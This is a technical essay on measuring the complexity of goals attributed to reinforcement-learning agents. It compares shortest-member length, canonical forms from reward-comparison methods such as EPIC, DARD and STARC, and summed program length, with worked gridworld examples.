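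The dense rewards that people write by hand are often longer as well. Vasan and colleagues compared −1 per step with two other rewards for their robot arm. One pays 1 while the fingertip is inside the target and 0 otherwise, and the other replaces the 0 with minus the distance to the target. The version with the distance is denser, and its description has to include the target and a formula for the distance. Agents learned fastest from it, but in the end the agents trained on −1 per step reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard one. (The comparison is not between equivalent rewards, since only the −1 version ends the episode at the target.)

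A denser reward can also have the same length as the sparse one. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in a maze where it earned a reward only for opening chests and needed a key for each one. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. They suggest that it learned to value keys partly because keys are less sparse than opened chests. Yet "1 per key" and "1 per chest opened" take about the same number of bits in any language that has a word for each.

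## Taking the shortest reward in the class

The rewards that express "reach the goal cell" include the step cost, which needs no cell number, the designer's reward, which needs ten bits for one, and a vast number of shaped rewards that take thousands of bits. The shortest-member length, L_min, depends only on the shortest of them. The argument for measuring a goal this way has three premises:

- A goal attribution is a claim about behaviour and nothing else.
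- All rewards in the class predict the same behaviour.
- An observer should not charge a description for features that make no difference to its predictions.

If all three are true, choosing a longer reward from the class only adds bits to the attribution, so the observer should measure the goal's complexity by the length of the shortest one.

### Is an attribution only about behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning, the practice of inferring rewards from behaviour, began with something close to this view. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Ng and Russell's remark from 2000 that a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a policy does. If a reward is just a compressed description of behaviour, two rewards that produce the same behaviour differ only in length.

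Some attributions also claim that a network internally represents a particular reward in the class. In the CoinRun experiments, the critic's estimates were highest near the wall, while the agent's actions fitted "go right". A claim about internal representation can be true of one member of a class and false of another, so measuring its complexity requires the length of the specific member, however long it is. L_min is suitable only for attributions that don't make such a claim.

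### Equivalent rewards that predict different behaviour

The class must contain only rewards with exactly the same optimal policies, so that all its members predict the same behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts by characterising a broader set, all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. That reward is about as short as a reward can be, so taking the shortest member of the set would make every behaviour equally simple.

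Even then, the rewards in the class lead to the same behavior only if the agent is perfect. Models of imperfect agents often make the probability of an action proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's value. In a single choice between actions worth 1 and 0, such an agent picks the better one 73% of the time. Doubling the reward raises this to 88% without changing the optimal policy. Shaping doesn't affect these probabilities, because it lowers the value of every action in state s by the same Φ(s). But two rewards that share only their optimal policies, like the two in the corridor, can lead to quite different mistakes.

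Agents that are still learning are another exception. Jenner and Gleave (2022) point out in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that shaping can make a good policy easier or harder to find, so a learning algorithm may well produce different policies when trained on two equivalent rewards.

The most serious problem arises when the environment changes. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) note in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* that moving a goal or slightly altering the transition probabilities can change the task that a fixed reward encodes. Suppose the goal cell in the 1,024-cell grid is cell 700, away from the walls, and the episode no longer ends there. The best policy under the goal reward is to go to cell 700 and then step off it and back on for ever, but all policies tie under the step cost because every step carries the same penalty.

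This may seem odd, since the two rewards differ only by shaping, and shaping is safe in every environment. But they differ only by shaping *until the episode ends*. Moves out of cell 700 used to be impossible, so the short description could assign them any value, and it gave them the same cost as all other moves. The potential was 1/γ in ordinary cells and 0 in cell 700, so true shaping gives a move out of cell 700

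0 + γ · (1/γ) − 0 = 1.

A dense reward that stays equivalent in the new environment therefore has to be "−(1 − γ)/γ per step, but 1 for leaving cell 700". This description includes the cell number, so it no longer saves ten bits.

The same thing happens in general. Let a class contain the rewards that agree on the optimal policies in every environment in some set. Adding environments to the set can remove rewards from the class but never add any, so L_min either rises or stays the same. An observer can make the premise true by including every environment in which the attribution is supposed to hold, but the shortest reward that supports this wider claim may take more bits to describe.

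### Paying for features that make no difference

The last premise is the easiest to accept, because description length already relies on it. A reward's description length is the length of its shortest code word, so longer code words, which may contain useless instructions, don't affect it. L_min is likewise the length of the shortest code word in the whole class.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues make a similar distinction between a concept, which they define as a set of paths that count as performing a task, and a representation of it, which has a size in bits. One concept can have several representations. Someone who measures a reward by its shortest program, but a goal by the full length of whichever reward in the class happens to come up, needs a reason to treat redundant programs differently from redundant rewards. A supporter of the summed length would agree that useless features should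 add nothing to a goal's complexity, but would also lower that complexity to account for the goal's other encodings.

### Simplifying a reward without changing the goal

Jenner and Gleave put a version of this idea into practice. They wanted to help people check a reward function that a neural network has learned from human feedback, before anyone uses it to train an agent. Such a reward can be hard to read just because it contains a lot of shaping. Their method, reward preprocessing, shapes the learned reward r with a potential Φ chosen to minimize the cost J of the result.

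Φ is a table of values in small environments and usually a small neural network in larger ones. Gradient descent adjusts it, and the method only has to evaluate r, so r can be any black box. They leave out rescaling because their plots can handle any scale. (They would have had to leave it out anyway, since multiplying a reward by a tiny constant would push either of their costs towards zero.)

The sparsity cost is the average size of the reward over a distribution of transitions:

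J_sparse(r) = E[f(r(s, a, s'))].

The smoothness cost is the average size of the change from one step to the next:

J_smooth(r) = E[f(r_t − r_{t+1})],

where r_t is the reward for step t.

In both, f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|). Jenner and Gleave used these functions instead of counting non-zero entries because gradient descent cannot minimise a count and a noisy reward is almost never exactly zero.

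The first tests of the method used 10-by-10 gridworlds. In one, the original reward was 1 on a goal square in the top-right corner and 0 elsewhere. Each test disguised this reward by shaping it with a different potential: the Manhattan distance to the goal (the number of horizontal and vertical steps), minus that distance, or random values. In each case preprocessing recovered something close to the original. In a second gridworld, the original reward favoured a particular diagonal path and was not sparse. Preprocessing again recovered something similar to the original, because the original still had a lower sparsity cost than its shaped versions.

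The results were worse for learned rewards. Jenner and Gleave trained some reward models on synthetic expert demonstrations and others on synthetic comparisons between pieces of behaviour. After preprocessing, the models trained on comparisons still looked very noisy, although the goal square tended to stand out a little more. The models trained on demonstrations were even further from the true reward.

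Shaping cannot remove noise because a potential has too few values. An open 10-by-10 grid has 360 moves between neighbouring cells and 100 ways of staying put, but a potential Φ has only 100 values, one per cell. Shaping changes the reward for staying in s by −(1 − γ)Φ(s), so cancelling the noise on staying put fixes Φ everywhere. Φ then cannot be adjusted to cancel the independent noise on the 360 moves between cells.

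They also tested the method on mountain car, a control task where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The task has infinitely many transitions, so they plotted the reward over time along expert trajectories. One reward model learned from comparisons based on the true reward, and another from comparisons based on a shaped version, to imitate people who give credit for partial progress. Preprocessing made both much simpler, especially the second, but noise remained. They then shaped the true reward by hand. For both linear potentials they tried, the method recovered the true reward exactly, up to a constant. For a more complex potential, it simplified the shaped reward considerably. The leftover noise in the learned rewards therefore probably comes from errors in learning them rather than a failure of the search.

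Noise can add many bits to L_min. If the noise on each of those 360 moves takes eight bits to record, the shortest member of the shaping class will probably take about 2,880 bits, even if the reward is otherwise "1 for the goal square". Jenner and Gleave suggest that a larger equivalence class might remove more of the noise, but could change the optimal policy in some environments. Even the coarsest relation, "same optimal policies", would help only sometimes. In the corridor, which has only one optimal policy, sufficiently small noise leaves that policy optimal. In a grid, many shortest routes are tied, and the slightest noise usually breaks the ties. The noisy reward then has fewer optimal policies than the clean one, so it belongs to a different class.

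### Fewest entries or fewest bits

Minimising J can select a reward other than the shortest, because J is not a description length. The two choices can differ widely, as in the 1,024-cell grid, where four of the 4,092 moves from cells outside the goal enter it. The goal reward is non-zero on only those four moves, while the step cost is non-zero on all 4,092.

| Cost | Goal reward | Step cost | Simpler reward |
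|---|---|---|---|
| Number of non-zero entries | 4 | 4,092 | goal reward |
| Sum of absolute values, γ = 0.9 | 4 | 454.7 | goal reward |
| Sum of absolute values, γ = 0.9999 | 4 | 0.41 | step cost |
| Average change between successive steps | above 0 | 0 | step cost |
| Bits to identify the target | 10 | 0 | step cost |

The sum of absolute values is J_sparse with f(x) = |x|, apart from a constant factor. People use it to approximate the number of non-zero entries, but here the two agree only while γ is below about 0.999. The equivalent step penalty is (1 − γ)/γ, so when γ is close enough to 1, thousands of these penalties add up to less than the four entries of 1. The smoothness measure agrees with program length at any γ, because a constant reward is perfectly smooth and needs only a short program.

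Researchers have treated sparse rewards as simple since the beginning of inverse reinforcement learning. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes how Ng and Russell penalized the sum of the reward's absolute values to encourage rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. A larger penalty makes the inferred reward "simpler". *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* uses the same idea when it samples sparse rewards.

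Sparsity is a sensible measure of how easily a person can take in a reward transition by transition. Jenner and Gleave note that a low cost is sufficient for a reward to be readable but not necessary, since a dense reward that takes only two values, depending on the region, is also easy to understand. They therefore recommend minimising several cost functions and showing the user all the results. That works well for inspection, but anyone who wants a single number for the complexity of a goal has to choose one cost function. If that number is meant to be a length in bits, counting non-zero entries can rank two rewards in the wrong order.

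### Why a search gives only an upper bound

Finding a 40-bit program that prints a reward in the class shows that L_min is at most 40. Showing that it is exactly 40 requires ruling out every shorter program. One can run them all and check whether any prints a member of the class. Checking a printed reward is easy in a finite environment, because one can solve for the optimal policies and compare them. But at any given time some of the programs will still be running, and no general method can tell which of these will never finish.

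A more ingenious method would not help, by the standard argument that K is uncomputable. Suppose that some procedure could compute L_min for every class, and make a numbered list of the classes in larger and larger grids, with one grid of each size. There are only finitely many programs shorter than a million bits, and each prints at most one reward. Some class on the list must therefore have an L_min of at least a million. Now write a program that goes down the list, computes each L_min, stops at the first class that reaches a million and prints one of its members. It has to contain the procedure and the number one million, which takes about 40 bits. If the procedure takes 100,000 bits, the whole program is only slightly longer than that, yet it prints a member of a class whose shortest member supposedly needs a million. So there is no such procedure. (If the procedure is longer, a larger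 number gives the same contradiction.)

Upper bounds can also mislead in comparisons between goals. If a search finds a 40-bit reward for one goal and a 45-bit reward for another, a longer search might reverse the order.

Exhaustive search can find the true minimum in a restricted language where every program halts. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) study one such language in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*. A reward machine is a small automaton whose nodes record the agent's progress through a multi-stage task. They call two machines policy-equivalent if their optimal policies are identical for every history, and a machine minimal if no equivalent one has fewer nodes. The size of a minimal machine is therefore a shortest-member measure that counts nodes instead of bits.

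The method turns the search into a logic problem for a solver. Whenever the agent acts differently in the same cell after two different histories, those histories must lead to different nodes. If the solver finds that no three-node machine satisfies all such constraints, three nodes are too few. Ensuring that longer histories would add nothing may require histories of up to |S|u² steps, where |S| is the number of states and u is the largest number of nodes allowed. For 16 cells and four nodes, that is 256 steps. In a four-room patrol task on a grid of that size, histories of up to nine steps were enough to recover the true machine, but they produced about 414 million pairs of histories that had to lead to different nodes.

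Counting nodes leaves out the assignment of cells to rooms, which the machine also needs. With four rooms and 16 cells, a plain list of each cell's room takes 32 bits.

### Searching for rewards written as code

Most systems that search for rewards as programs do not penalise length. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write reward functions in Python from examples of expert behaviour. The model proposes a set of rewards, and a fitness score measures how well each one gives high values to expert states and low values to others. The model then uses the states that a reward got wrong to rewrite its code, and the best versions go on to the next round. The fitness score does not include length, and the model is prompted to write general, modular code rather than short code.

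One resulting reward function, for setting a timer on an Android phone, is about 220 lines long. It gives 0.2 for opening the right tab, up to 0.7 for typing correct digits and 100 for setting the requested time. A sparse version that gave only the 100 would not be much shorter, because most of the code reads the screen and the instruction.

GRACE does not keep its rewards within one equivalence class either. Sapora and colleagues give a reward for a simple BabyAI grid task that pays 100 when the agent faces the target and 1/(1 + d) at a distance of d cells. With their discount factor of 0.999, an agent next to the target but not yet facing it gains 0.5 by waiting a step and loses only 0.1. The optimal policy is therefore to wait until the episode is about to end before facing the target, which is not optimal under a sparse reward for facing the target.

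Penalising length might have made some of GRACE's mistakes more common. In a task that required opening two doors in order, it often proposed a reward that ignored the order. In another, which required putting two balls in the correct rooms, the reward sometimes gave credit for picking them up and dropping them anywhere. Both rewards leave out a condition, so they are probably shorter than the correct ones. Sapora and colleagues note that a suitable counterexample fixes such errors. The counterexample shows that the short reward and the intended one belong to different classes.

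Other program searches treat length in various ways:

- In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (2021), the search fills in the holes in a reward program, so the program's outline largely determines its length.
- Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, generate new goals instead of inferring them from behaviour. They translated 98 games that people had invented into programs, then trained a score to tell these from corrupted copies. The size of a program is among the 89 features of the score, but with learned weights instead of a fixed penalty. Redundant expressions count against a program.
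- A follow-up, *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (2025), does infer goals, by asking which of two to eight candidate programs best explains how a person launched a ball. It did substantially better than chance with no prior over goals, and hence with no penalty for long ones.
- Memery and Subr (2026), in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, subtract a length penalty from the fitness of their programs. These programs detect events such as collisions, however, and the penalty does not apply to the reward programs built from them.

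Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS) penalizes the length of the goal itself. It represents a task as an automaton that accepts some paths and rejects others, and it searches for the task that minimizes the size of the automaton's encoding plus the *surprise* of the demonstrations. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the demonstrations' probability if the agent were pursuing that task.

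In Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' example, an agent on an 8-by-8 grid has to avoid lava and reach a recharging tile. It slips into water and then detours to a drying tile. The detour is surprising under a small automaton that encodes only "avoid lava and recharge". Adding the rule "dry off between water and recharging" makes the automaton larger but the detour expected, and surprise falls by more than the extra bits needed to describe the rule. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022) uses the same sum of description bits and surprise for tasks made up of several automata.

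Two automata that predict the same behaviour have the same surprise, so the smaller one has the smaller sum. DISS therefore applies the shortest-member rule without defining an equivalence class. It also handles noise better, because it can accept a slightly worse prediction for a much shorter task. But its search is a form of simulated annealing, which tries random changes and keeps the promising ones, so the size it reports is again an upper bound.

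### The designer's reward

One objection to L_min is that the shortest reward may not be the one the designer had in mind. The designer of the corridor wrote "1 per step in the last cell", and x' − x is shorter. But an optimal agent behaves the same way under both, so watching it in the corridor could not show which reward it has. Evidence for the designer's version would have to come from elsewhere, such as the designer's notes.

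This reply is convincing as long as L_min is used only as a number. Whatever reward the designer wrote, the behaviour still takes at most that many bits to explain. The reply is less convincing if someone uses the shortest reward itself to predict what the agent will do elsewhere. On CoinRun's training levels, "go right" is roughly equivalent to "get the coin" and can be much shorter. It also better predicted what the agents did once the coin had moved, but the definition of L_min does not guarantee this. Which of two equivalent rewards an agent appears to follow in a new environment depends on how it learned. When a few training levels had the coin elsewhere, "get the coin" became the better predictor.

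## Taking one canonical reward for each class

Searching a class for its shortest reward yields only an upper bound on that reward's length. A canonicaliser makes the search unnecessary, since an observer can apply it to any reward in the class and measure the length of the result.

### What the rule has to do

A canonicaliser must map equivalent rewards to the same output, and that output must belong to the same class as the rewards. Rewards from different classes then have different outputs, because no reward belongs to two classes. Two rewards therefore express the same goal exactly when their outputs are equal.

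"Take the shortest member, and the alphabetically first if several tie" satisfies both conditions, and its canonical length is simply L_min. But nobody can carry this rule out in general. The practical rules work by undoing potential shaping. Suppose one can calculate from any reward R a number u(s) for each state, and that shaping R with a potential Φ lowers u(s) by exactly Φ(s). Then

R(s, a, s') + γu(s') − u(s)

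comes out the same before and after shaping, because whatever Φ adds to R, the change in u takes away again. The rules differ mainly in what they use for u.

Researchers built all of these rules to compare rewards, usually a learned reward with the intended one. A rule works for that purpose if it maps equivalent rewards to the same point, however many bits that point takes to write down. Measuring length is a new use for these rules, and some of their properties suit it badly.

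### Averages over random moves

The earliest rule comes from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, and is part of a distance between rewards called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). For u(s), EPIC uses the average reward for jumping from s to a random state:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')].

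Here S and S' are independent random states and A is a random action, from distributions that the user chooses. Write M for the average of Φ over random states. Shaping R with Φ then changes the four terms by

- γΦ(s') − Φ(s),
- γ²M − γΦ(s'),
- Φ(s) − γM,
- γM − γ²M,

which add up to zero. EPIC therefore removes shaping. It leaves scale alone at this stage, because the distance compares the two canonical rewards by their correlation, which ignores positive scaling.

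The formula contains no transition probabilities, and S' can be any state, including one the agent could never reach from s in a single step. Gleave and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a transition that is impossible in training may be possible where the agent is deployed. But in a typical environment, most pairs of states are impossible transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10-by-10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. An agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Skalse and colleagues, in their work on invariance, count changing the reward of an impossible transition as a case of S'-redistribution, so two rewards that order all policies the same way can have different EPIC forms.

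*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) tests a shaped version of the true reward in which random noise replaces the values on impossible transitions. In a simulated robot arm, agents trained on this noisy version did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, with an average return of 83.4 against 82.4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was still 0.53, on a scale from 0 to 1.

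Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws next states from the environment's transition probabilities:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')],

where S' follows s and S'' follows s'. DARD gave the noisy reward a distance of zero. Its last term can still involve impossible transitions, because it pairs a successor of s with a successor of s', and the agent may be unable to move from one to the other. This term also depends on s and s' jointly, which no shaping term can do. DARD's output therefore generally lies outside the class of the reward it started from, so DARD is not a canonicaliser in the sense needed here, and nothing stops its output from being shorter than the shortest member.

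### The value of a fixed policy

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, set a stricter standard. Their canonicalisation functions have to be linear, and have to remove S'-redistribution as well as shaping. Their simplest example is value-adjusted levelling, or VAL. Fix any policy π, let V(s) be the return that π earns on average from state s under R, and set

C(R)(s, a, s') = the expected value of R(s, a, S') + γV(S') − V(s),

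where S' is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. Shaping with Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so V can serve as u. The average over S' removes S'-redistribution, and impossible transitions have no influence because they have probability zero. The result depends only on s and a.

The canonical rewards in each state average zero under π, so a state with |A| actions has |A| − 1 free numbers. For the three-by-three grid, the full reward table has 324 entries, while the canonical reward has 27 free numbers.

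VAL needs V and either the transition probabilities or the ability to sample from them. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that computing V can take about as much work as training a policy, and comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid that work. This is a minor problem when measuring length in a small environment, where V can be found by solving a set of linear equations with one unknown per state.

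### The smallest member, and gauge fixing

Another option is to pick the member of the class with the smallest norm, a measure of a reward's overall size. Skalse and colleagues prove that exactly one member has the smallest L₂ norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), with or without weights. Under other norms, several members may tie for smallest, so a rule like "minimise the sum of absolute values" would also need a way to break ties.

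Jenner and colleagues derive a similar rule from calculus. They treat states as points and possible transitions as arrows between them, each with a positive weight w. The shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) then acts as a gradient. The divergence of a reward at state s is the weighted sum of the rewards on arrows out of s, minus γ times the weighted sum of the rewards on arrows into s, all divided by a weight for s. Every shaping class contains exactly one reward whose divergence is zero in every state, and this reward also has the smallest weighted L₂ norm in the class. Finding it requires knowing the possible transitions and their weights, but not their probabilities. Choosing this reward removes differences due to shaping, but not those due to S'-redistribution among possible transitions.

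Jenner and colleagues compare this choice to gauge fixing in physics. In classical mechanics, a function called the Lagrangian determines how a system moves, much as a reward function determines what an optimal agent does. Adding the time derivative of any function of position and time to the Lagrangian leaves the motion unchanged. Physicists call such a change a gauge transformation, and potential shaping is the counterpart for reward functions. Fixing the gauge means imposing an extra condition, such as zero divergence, that only one of the equivalent descriptions meets. Physicists choose the condition for convenience, and a different choice gives formulas of a different length for the same motion.

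| Rule | Needs transition probabilities | Removes | Output stays in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | no | shaping | yes |
| DARD | yes | shaping | generally not |
| Value-adjusted levelling | yes | shaping, S'-redistribution | yes |
| Smallest L₂ norm in *STARC* | yes | shaping, S'-redistribution | yes |
| Zero divergence | no, only which transitions are possible | shaping | yes |

None of these rules removes positive scaling. *STARC* does so by dividing the result by a norm.

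### Three states

A small example shows how the rules differ. An agent starts in state x, where it can stay or advance to y. In y it can stay or advance to T, an absorbing state. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The goal reward is 1 for entering T from x or y, and 0 otherwise. The step cost is −1/9, or −0.111, for every transition out of x or y, and 0 for every transition out of T. The two rewards are equivalent in this environment by the same shaping that turned the goal reward into a step cost on the 1,024-cell grid.

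Let EPIC sample the three states uniformly. Under the goal reward, a jump from x or y to a random state earns 1/3 on average, because one of the three destinations is T. A jump out of T earns 0. The average over all starting states is 2/9. For the terminating transition, from y to T, EPIC therefore gives

1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1/3 − 0.9 × 2/9 = 0.467.

Under the step cost, a jump from x or y earns −1/9 wherever it lands, a jump out of T earns 0, and the overall average is −2/27. EPIC gives

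−1/9 + 0.9 × 0 + 1/9 + 0.9 × 2/27 = 0.067.

So two rewards that no behaviour can tell apart have different canonical forms. The difference comes from the transitions from T to x and from T to y, which cannot occur. Both rewards put 0 there, but shaping the goal reward with Φ = 1/γ in x and y and 0 in T gives these transitions a value of 1. If the step cost also had a 1 there, a jump out of T would earn 2/3 on average, the overall average would be 4/27, and EPIC would give

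−1/9 + 0.9 × 2/3 + 1/9 − 0.9 × 4/27 = 0.467,

the same as for the goal reward. With all nine pairs of states weighted equally, the correlation between the two EPIC forms is 0.61, which makes the EPIC distance 0.44. A larger environment does not help. On the 1,024-cell grid, the values on the terminating transition are 0.998 and 0.100.

For value-adjusted levelling, let π toss a fair coin between staying and advancing. Under the goal reward, V(T) is 0, and

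V(y) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9 × V(y),

so V(y) = 10/11 = 0.909. In the same way, V(x) = 90/121 = 0.744. The terminating transition gets

1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.909 = 0.091.

Under the step cost, V(x) and V(y) are both lower by 1/γ = 1.111, which makes V(y) = −0.202. The terminating transition gets

−0.111 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.202 = 0.091.

The values on the other transitions also match, and so do the two rewards' divergence-free forms, because both rules ignore the impossible transitions out of T.

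| Transition | Goal reward | Step cost | EPIC of goal reward | EPIC of step cost | VAL of either | Zero divergence, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay in x | 0 | −0.111 | −0.233 | −0.033 | −0.074 | −0.051 |
| x to y | 0 | −0.111 | −0.233 | −0.033 | 0.074 | 0.005 |
| stay in y | 0 | −0.111 | −0.233 | −0.033 | −0.091 | −0.057 |
| y to T | 1 | −0.111 | 0.467 | 0.067 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| stay in T | 0 | 0 | −0.200 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.046 |

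(The last column gives all transitions equal weight and counts staying in T twice, once for each action.)

Every column still expresses the original goal. For example, an agent in y that terminates at once gets a return exactly 1 higher than an agent that stays in y forever, under both original rewards and both EPIC forms. Under the EPIC forms, this holds only if the agent keeps collecting the reward for staying in T, so T must be a state the agent remains in, not the end of the episode.

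DARD converts both rewards to 0.05 on the terminating transition. But if it draws its two next states independently, it converts the reward for staying in y to −0.275 under the goal reward and −0.05 under the step cost, because its last term includes the impossible move from T to y. This also changes the goal, since an agent that stays in x forever and one that moves to y and stays there both earn 0 under the original goal reward, but earn 0 and −2.475 under DARD's version.

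### How long the standard form is

The goal reward is non-zero on one of the agent's six possible moves, but its divergence-free form is non-zero on all six. The L₂ rule tends to make sparse rewards dense because it minimises a sum of squares, and one large entry adds more to that sum than many small ones with the same total. Jenner and Gleave's preprocessing minimised something closer to the sum of absolute values and could recover a sparse reward from a shaped one.

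The exact entries in the last column are −900, 90, −1,010, 182 and 819, all divided by 17,653. In a language that writes rewards as tables of numbers, each numerator takes about 11 bits, before counting the common denominator. Identifying T among three states takes 1.6 bits.

A dense canonical form can also be short. On the 1,024-cell grid, the EPIC form of the goal reward is non-zero on all 1,048,576 pairs of states, but it takes only four values, depending on whether the agent starts in the goal cell and whether it lands there. Describing it requires only these values and the goal cell, which takes 10 bits to specify. The EPIC form of the step cost needs the same 10 bits, because its values also differ between moves into the goal cell and other moves. The step cost therefore loses the advantage in length that it had before EPIC was applied.

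Value-adjusted levelling with a random policy does much worse on this grid. V(s) depends on how soon a randomly moving agent would reach the goal cell, which differs between almost all cells except those that mirror each other. Listing V at 8 bits per cell takes 8,184 bits. A small fixed language usually can't avoid this list, but a universal language can describe the canonical reward as "apply the rule to the goal reward", which limits the increase to the length of the rule and the environment.

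Dividing by a norm can also make entries irrational. The L₂ norm of the divergence-free reward is the square root of 182/17,653, and after division the entry for the terminating transition is that same irrational number, about 0.102. A table with a fixed number of digits can only approximate it. A program can compute it to any requested precision, so K stays finite and small, but the table and the program then describe different rewards. If all entries are rational before scaling, dividing by the largest absolute value or scaling to the smallest possible whole numbers avoids roots. Each of these choices gives a slightly different length.

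### A reward for every optimal action

The coarsest relation puts two rewards in one class if they have the same optimal policies. None of the rules above is a canonicaliser for this relation, because rewards in the same class can order suboptimal policies differently. A simpler rule, which assigns a reward of 1 to each optimal action in each state and 0 to every other action, does work.

This rule gives every member of the class the same output, since the members agree on which actions are optimal. The output also belongs to the class. No step gives a reward above 1, so no policy's return can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and a policy achieves this return from every state exactly when it always takes actions that were optimal under the original reward. The output meets Skalse and Abate's condition for this relation with Ψ equal to 1/(1 − γ) in every state, because an optimal action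 gives 1 + γ/(1 − γ) = 1/(1 − γ) = Ψ and any other action gives 1 less.

In the three-state example, the canonical reward gives 1 for advancing in x or y and 1 for any action in T. The rewards in T matter in larger environments, where an agent might otherwise avoid the terminal state to keep collecting reward. If the episode instead ends at T, subtracting 1 from every reward removes this incentive. Optimal actions then get 0 and all others −1, as in the reward made to fit an arbitrary policy on the three-by-three grid.

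With this rule, the canonical length of a goal is the length of a table of its optimal behaviour. In the corridor this table is short, because the designer's sparse reward and the reward for distance gained both become "1 for moving right", which contains no cell number. On the 1,024-cell grid, each cell outside the goal has 15 possible sets of optimal moves, so a plain list takes about 4,000 bits. If the grid has no inner walls, "1 for each move that brings the agent closer to cell 700" specifies the same reward with 10 bits for the cell number plus a formula for distance.

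Inner walls make the table harder to compress. In a maze with exactly one path between any two cells, each of the 1,023 cells outside the goal has one optimal move. Together these moves pass through every opening in the maze, so the canonical reward encodes the maze's entire layout. At two bits per cell it takes 2,046 bits, nearly all of them describing the maze, while the designer's reward still specifies one cell in 10 bits.

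### Reasons to use a fixed rule, and their limits

Canonical length is attractive mainly because anyone can find the representative with a procedure that is sure to finish. VAL and the zero-divergence rule require solving linear equations, and the table of optimal actions requires solving an ordinary planning problem. Two observers who start from different members of a class get the same representative, so their results do not depend on the length or luck of a search. If the code is a fixed table format, they can also compute the representative's length exactly. This is not possible with K, because finding the shortest program for the canonical reward is still an open-ended search, although each candidate only has to match one known function instead of any member of a class.

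Observers also agree only if they calculate the canonical reward exactly. Skalse and colleagues estimated a VAL-based distance by sampling in the robot-arm environment, and got 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the real distance is 0. The estimates still ranked four other rewards in the expected order by their distance from the true one, so the error did little harm there. But sampling noise adds to the length of a canonical reward, because every random digit has to be written down. Missing data has a similar effect. Nyanhongo and colleagues shaped a constant reward with random potentials 1,000 times and computed the EPIC form of one transition. The result was always the same when every transition was available, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of them missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. Their own rule, SRRD, was more stable. It adds four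 more averages to the formula and uses mostly transitions that follow one another in the data.

A deeper objection is that the rule is a convention, and changing it can reverse which of two goals counts as more complex. In the three-state example, value-adjusted levelling could instead use a policy π that always stays or one that always advances. The two goals to compare are the goal reward and a delay penalty, which is −1 for each step that the agent stays in x or y and 0 otherwise. They have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently, so they are different goals under the finer relations.

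| Policy π used by the rule | Canonical form of the goal reward | Canonical form of the delay penalty |
|---|---|---|
| always stay | 1 for y to T | 1 for x to y, 10 for y to T |
| always advance | −0.09 for staying in x, −0.1 for staying in y | −1 for staying in x or y |

If π always stays, the goal reward keeps its single non-zero value and the delay penalty needs two. If π always advances, the goal reward needs two and the delay penalty keeps one. A code that uses extra bits for each distinct value will therefore make the goal reward simpler under the first π and the delay penalty simpler under the second. Nothing in an agent's behaviour, or in either goal, favours one π. The weights in the zero-divergence rule can also be chosen freely. Jenner and colleagues note that in a continuous environment even equal weights would depend on how one parameterises the states and actions.

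The canonical length also leaves out the bits that specify π, the weights or the transition probabilities, because they belong to the rule. Someone could therefore write a rule that returns a hand-picked short reward for one favoured class and follows VAL for all others. This rule would satisfy both conditions for a canonicaliser, and the favoured goal would look simple. Publishing the rule before looking at any goal makes this harder. So does requiring the rule to be linear, which *STARC* does.

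Measuring a goal by its canonical reward can count environment detail as part of the goal, but correcting for this can count part of the goal as environment detail. In the maze, the canonical reward contains the map, so the map adds to the goal's measured length. If a builder closes one opening far from cell 700 and opens another, that length may change although the designer's instruction has not. An observer can exclude the map by counting only the bits needed by a reader who already has a full description of the environment. However, the goal of reaching a cell where the episode ends then takes almost no bits, because the termination rule already names that cell, while the goal of reaching an ordinary cell still takes 10 bits.

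## Counting every encoding of the goal

The summed length needs no canonicaliser because it counts every code word of every reward in the class. A class can have many code words for two reasons.

Many programs can compute the same reward. The step cost on the 1,024-cell grid is "−1/9 for every step", but a longer program could first check whether the agent moved left and then return −1/9 in either case. Different rewards can also produce the same behaviour, as the goal reward and the step cost do. Suppose each of these two rewards has two 10-bit programs and their class has no other programs. Each reward then has a summed length of 9 bits, since 2 × 2⁻¹⁰ = 2⁻⁹. The class has four programs, so its summed length is 8 bits, while its shortest-member length is 10 bits.

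Counting the programs for one reward requires only a choice of language, but counting programs across several rewards also requires deciding which rewards express the same goal. Someone who claims that a network internally represents the step cost can count all the programs for the step cost, but has no reason to add those for the goal reward.

### Choices that make no difference

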